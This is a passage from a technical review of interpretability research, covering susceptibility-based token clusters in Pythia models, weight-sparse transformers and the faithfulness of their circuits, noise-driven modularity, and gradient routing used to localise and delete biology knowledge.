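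Baker and colleagues name the quality of the sampling as their main limitation, and experiments by Ji and colleagues give reason for concern. Ji and colleagues ran the same type of sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, on Pythia-1B with standard settings. None of the runs stayed in the region where the model's predictions were preserved, and at the smaller of two step sizes the weights typically moved by three times their usual size. When the samples were held close enough to stay in that region, the loss had almost no effect on where they went. The susceptibility experiments used different models and settings, so their samples may have stayed closer. If they did not, a susceptibility describes a broad neighbourhood that includes damaged versions of the model.

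### Clusters of tokens are not clusters of weights

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the measure to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, they computed one susceptibility per attention head. After removing the response that all heads share, they connected each token to the 45 others with the most similar susceptibilities and looked for clusters in the resulting graph.

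They judged a cluster by its conductance, the share of its edge weight that leads outside it, as in the n-cut. Their algorithm starts a random walk from a random token, ranks the other tokens by how often the walk visits them, and cuts the ranking where the resulting cluster has the lowest conductance. It discards clusters that are too large or too small, removes the tokens it has processed, and starts again.

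The analysis produced 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, and the opening bracket in f(x) falls into different clusters from the opening brackets in a list numbered (a), (b), (c). Other clusters group different tokens that have the same use, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or single letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 clusters and judged that, in most of them, one theme described more than 90% of the examples.

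Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature from sparse autoencoders. A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the proportion, because a token can activate several features but belongs to at most one cluster. The matches still show that two quite different methods find similar patterns in text.

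What the algorithm groups, though, is tokens. A cluster for closing quotation marks shows that the model's heads respond alike to many closing quotation marks, but it does not show that any set of weights is reserved for them. The clusters may even owe more to the text than to the particular model. In Gordon and colleagues' theory, the response to a token is a sum over patterns in the data,

χ(x, y) = Σ s(x, y) χ_pattern − a constant.

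The numbers s measure how much each pattern explains why y follows x, and depend only on the data. The vectors χ_pattern contain the model's responses. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will have similar values of s, so they will fall close together in any model that responds to those patterns. This is consistent with the finding that the clusters from Pythia-14M remained recognisable when the researchers recomputed the susceptibilities with larger Pythia models, which have entirely different weights (up to 1.4 billion of them).

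Averaging the rows of the response table for one cluster of tokens is a first step towards linking that cluster to parameters, because it gives a profile of how strongly each head responds to the cluster. But two clusters with different profiles can still involve all the same heads in different proportions. Even a profile concentrated on one head would not show which of that head's weights or directions were involved.

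A finer comparison would need smaller parts as columns, such as neurons or the rank-one subcomponents of a parameter decomposition. This is possible in principle, because Baker and colleagues define a component as any subset of the weights, and the definition could be extended to movement along a single direction. It would be expensive, because each component needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues put the cost of analysing the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at about $5,000. At that price per head, analysing 10,000 parts would cost about $130,000.

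Another option is to let φ be the weights themselves. The susceptibilities would then form a vector in parameter space, which shows how the average weights would shift if the tokens in a cluster became more common. Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, this vector is

−(cH + γI)⁻¹ g,

where H is the Hessian, g is the gradient of the cluster's average loss, I is the identity matrix and γ is the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. It would be the counterpart of the step from an eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel to a direction in the weights. With the 400 samples per component that Gordon and colleagues used, an estimate for millions of weights would be very noisy, so computing the formula from an approximate Hessian might work better.

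Either route would produce only candidates, which researchers would have to test by removal, as they would a direction derived from the kernel. They would also have to remove candidates for several clusters together, because the effect of a joint removal can be hard to predict from the effects of separate ones, as with the heads in layer 0 of Pythia-1B.

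## Networks trained to keep circuits apart

Most of the networks described so far were trained only to do their tasks well, and researchers searched them for separate circuits afterwards. Researchers can also change the training to make circuits more likely to have their own weights. How much the training has to change, and with what drawbacks, indicates how far ordinary training falls short of producing such circuits.

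Some designers put a general pressure on the network, such as a limit on its connections, and let training determine which modules form. Others decide in advance which weights will hold which ability. The first approach gives some evidence about how networks divide up a task, but the second shows only that a network can work with the division its designer chose.

### Penalising long connections

Brain-inspired modular training, proposed by Liu and colleagues, is an early example of a general pressure towards modularity. It gives every neuron a position in space and penalises each connection according to its length and the size of its weight. It also occasionally swaps the positions of two neurons, which changes the lengths of their connections but not what the network computes. On small problems, neurons with related functions ended up close together.

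In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether such training makes circuits easier to find. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in five ways, from no penalty to the full method. To look for a circuit that detects closed loops, he ran each network on a 3 and copied in activations from its run on an 8, one neuron at a time. He took as the circuit the neurons that moved the output closest to the output for the 8. He reports that the full method gave better and sparser circuits than the alternatives, and in less time.

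This is weak evidence that the circuits were separate. The test assumes that the network has a circuit for loops, and a penalty on weights would leave any circuit with fewer connections, whether or not it shared them with other circuits.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the number of connections directly. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

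Limiting the number of nonzero weights removes much of the freedom to rotate a network's internal axes. The copying network from the first section needs four nonzero weights before the rotation and eight after it, so a limit of four would rule out the rotated version. The limit therefore favours computations that line up with individual neurons and individual axes of the residual stream.

To extract circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask over units that were individual neurons, attention head channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one axis of the residual stream. The masked network had to reach a set loss on the task with as few units as possible, while the removed units stayed at their average activation. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero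 weights that connect the remaining units.

On average across the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the limit) that had the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only a circuit's few units from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

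Even here, the separation is incomplete. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections in total, 32 of them outside the circuit. Six channels in a circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 connections in total. On more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Allowing fewer nonzero weights, with the total number of weights fixed, gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions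 of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this limit and the extra computation as obstacles.

### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison on children's stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the pruning method could also find circuits for things the model does not do. In one test, the answer counted as correct was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 units chose between these words with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten units for choosing between "he" and "she".

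Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have relied largely on the first name. Many pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences. Some units had a different role in the pruned model than in the full one.

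Drori removed units by setting them to zero, which is harsher than setting them to their average, as Gao and colleagues did, and suspects that averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. Drori sees the results as evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. The results still make the factor of 16 harder to interpret, because it compares the smallest circuits that pruning can find, which may not be the ones the models use.

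Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time over ordinary text, without pruning. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule held undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The table shows how many nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed on new text.

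| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, children's stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, children's stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they can refer only to nearby tokens, so the method misses weights with more abstract roles. It also has trouble with weights whose removal barely affects the loss, and nearly all the weights in the dense models are of this kind. Still, the comparison is better evidence than circuit size that sparse training gives some individual weights a narrow use.

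### What sparse models imply about ordinary ones

There is some evidence that sparse and dense models use similar algorithms. The sparse model's bracket circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The sparse model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change onto the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The method worked less well in a second example.

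Similar algorithms may still be located in different parts of different networks. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits from the dense version with circuits from a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. The overlap between their most important attention heads looked high at first, but fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. A sparse model's circuit is therefore a poor guide to where the corresponding circuit is in a dense model.

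Sparse activations can also separate functions without restricting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained a small language model with very wide MLP layers in which only eight neurons could be active per token. Its neurons were much easier to interpret than those of a dense model with the same loss. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. So a computation done by single-purpose neurons in one network can be done by thoroughly mixed neurons in another, although a network trained in the usual way may mix them more or less than one trained by imitation.

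The factor of 16 counts individual weights, so it does not show whether a dense model's circuits are localised in directions. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, where they approximated each matrix W of an ordinary trained model as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a rank-one piece that connects only a few inputs to a few outputs.

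They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, and also trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million. The rewritten model had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after brief training of its nonzero values. The model trained from scratch reached 3.45 with more than 100 times as much text.

On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two models were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt performance or even improved it, while removing the rewritten model's circuit hurt performance as expected. Yan and colleagues left out the limit on activations that Gao and colleagues used, which may have put the sparse model at a disadvantage.

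An ordinary model may therefore have more compact circuits than are apparent from its individual weights. The evidence is limited because the rewritten model needed further training to work well and is no longer quite the same as the original.

### Noise that favours separate modules

Adding noise to neurons can also separate circuits, as a limit on weights can. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) did this in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, using a network with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each output had to be a different nonlinear function of one input, so the task consisted of four independent parts. The network could keep these parts apart throughout, or mix them in the early layers and separate them again later.

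During training, a neuron with activation h received random noise with variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, the variance is the same for every neuron. With α = 1, the noise resembles the variability of biological neurons, and with α = 2, its typical size is proportional to |h|.

Qian and colleagues looked for modules by linking neurons in a layer that had similar incoming weights, ignoring signs, and applying spectral clustering. Four separate modules should give four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1. The networks trained with α = 1 and α = 2 had a large gap after the fourth eigenvalue, but the network trained with α = 0 did not, and its connections remained mixed.

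As a control, they trained a linear network without bias terms to copy the four inputs, again with α = 2. It stayed densely connected. To see why, take a network with one hidden layer and let w_ij be the weight from hidden neuron j to output i. If σ sets the strength of the noise, the noise raises the expected squared error by

σ² Σ w_ij² |h_j|^α.

With α = 0, this is just a penalty on squared weights, like weight decay. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so mixing the signals doesn't increase the penalty.

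If α = 2, the network is linear, and the inputs are independent with equal variance, each hidden neuron contributes the squared length of its incoming weights times the squared length of its outgoing weights, apart from a constant. In the copying network, both lengths are 1 for each of the two hidden neurons, so the total is 2 before and after the rotation. Mixing adds noise from input 2 to output 1, but it also spreads input 1 over two neurons with independent noise, and the two effects cancel.

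A nonlinearity probably upsets this balance. A ReLU neuron bends the network's output where the neuron's input crosses zero. If that input is x₁ + x₂, the bend depends on both variables, so other neurons have to cancel it in any output that should depend only on x₁. Suppose two neurons contribute 5 and −5 to an output, each with 10% noise. The contributions cancel, but the noise leaves a typical error of 0.7. Noise that grows with activity therefore penalises neurons that cancel each other, while constant noise adds the same error however active they are.

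Qian and colleagues also report that ReLU promotes modules better than tanh or the sigmoid function, because its output has no upper limit. This fits the result that recurrent networks kept two tasks on separate neurons much less well with tanh than with softplus.

The result may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' image classifiers more clusterable, because the variance that dropout adds to an activation h is proportional to h², as it is when α = 2.

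Qian and colleagues did not assign neurons to functions, so these modules formed during training, although the task itself was modular by design. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but raised the error on new data, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of independent parts. Predicting text is not divided into independent functions with separate inputs and outputs, so the same noise might not produce such modules in a language model. The result for α = 0 applies more directly, and suggests that ordinary weight decay does little to keep a network's circuits on separate neurons.

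### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing goes furthest in imposing modules, because the designer chooses which weights form a module and what they will learn. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) leave the network's computation unchanged but multiply its gradients by a mask that depends on the training example, so that selected data update only selected parts of the network. Deleting those parts after training removes what the network learned there.

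Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 700 million weights, routing the gradients of 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. At this point the neurons were not a virology module, since the rest of the model depended on them.

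A short repair removed much of the initial effect. The researchers trained the model on general text for 32 steps and then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training on two biology texts. Afterwards, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text, so the lasting damage was still greater on biology.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prevented most of the damage to other abilities by also training their model to work without the weights reserved for a topic. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the model ran with the reserved weights set to zero. The remaining articles trained all the weights as usual.

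After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, even among models with the same loss on general topics. General performance fell by about as much as if the model had received 5% less computation. Performance on medicine, chemistry and earth science also fell, but by less than in a model trained without articles on those subjects.

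They then measured how much biology text each model had to be trained on to match the biology loss of a model trained on everything. RMU, the comparison method, fine-tunes an ordinary trained model to scramble its internal representations of the unwanted subject.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Training without biology articles | 85 |
| Training without biology and related articles | 92 |
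| Gradient routing, then deletion | 92 |

By this measure, deleting the knowledge worked about as well as never training on it. Deletion did slightly better than leaving out only the biology articles, but that may be partly because the routed model performed somewhat worse in general. The models were small, and Shilov and colleagues measured loss rather than the ability to do anything dangerous. They expect that someone could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

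Designers don't fully determine what these modules learn. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with some weights reserved for Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly updated the reserved weights. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, deleting the reserved weights left the model only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once some weights are good at one kind of data, they reduce the error on similar data, which leaves less for other weights to learn.

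The reserved weights can depend on the rest of the model, which has learned to work without them. While the model processes a biology article, for example, the reserved weights can use everything that the other weights compute, such as grammar or the meaning of common words. An ability can therefore be removable even if the weights reserved for it could not carry it out alone.

Gradient routing can train a language model to keep its knowledge of a broad subject in a small set of weights, with a modest performance penalty that is much smaller than that of weight sparsity. This doesn't show that ordinary models do the same, because the training rule determined where the knowledge was stored. The rapid recovery of biology knowledge after RMU is consistent with ordinary models not storing it in a small set of weights, but doesn't establish this, because RMU doesn't try to find and delete the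 weights that hold it.
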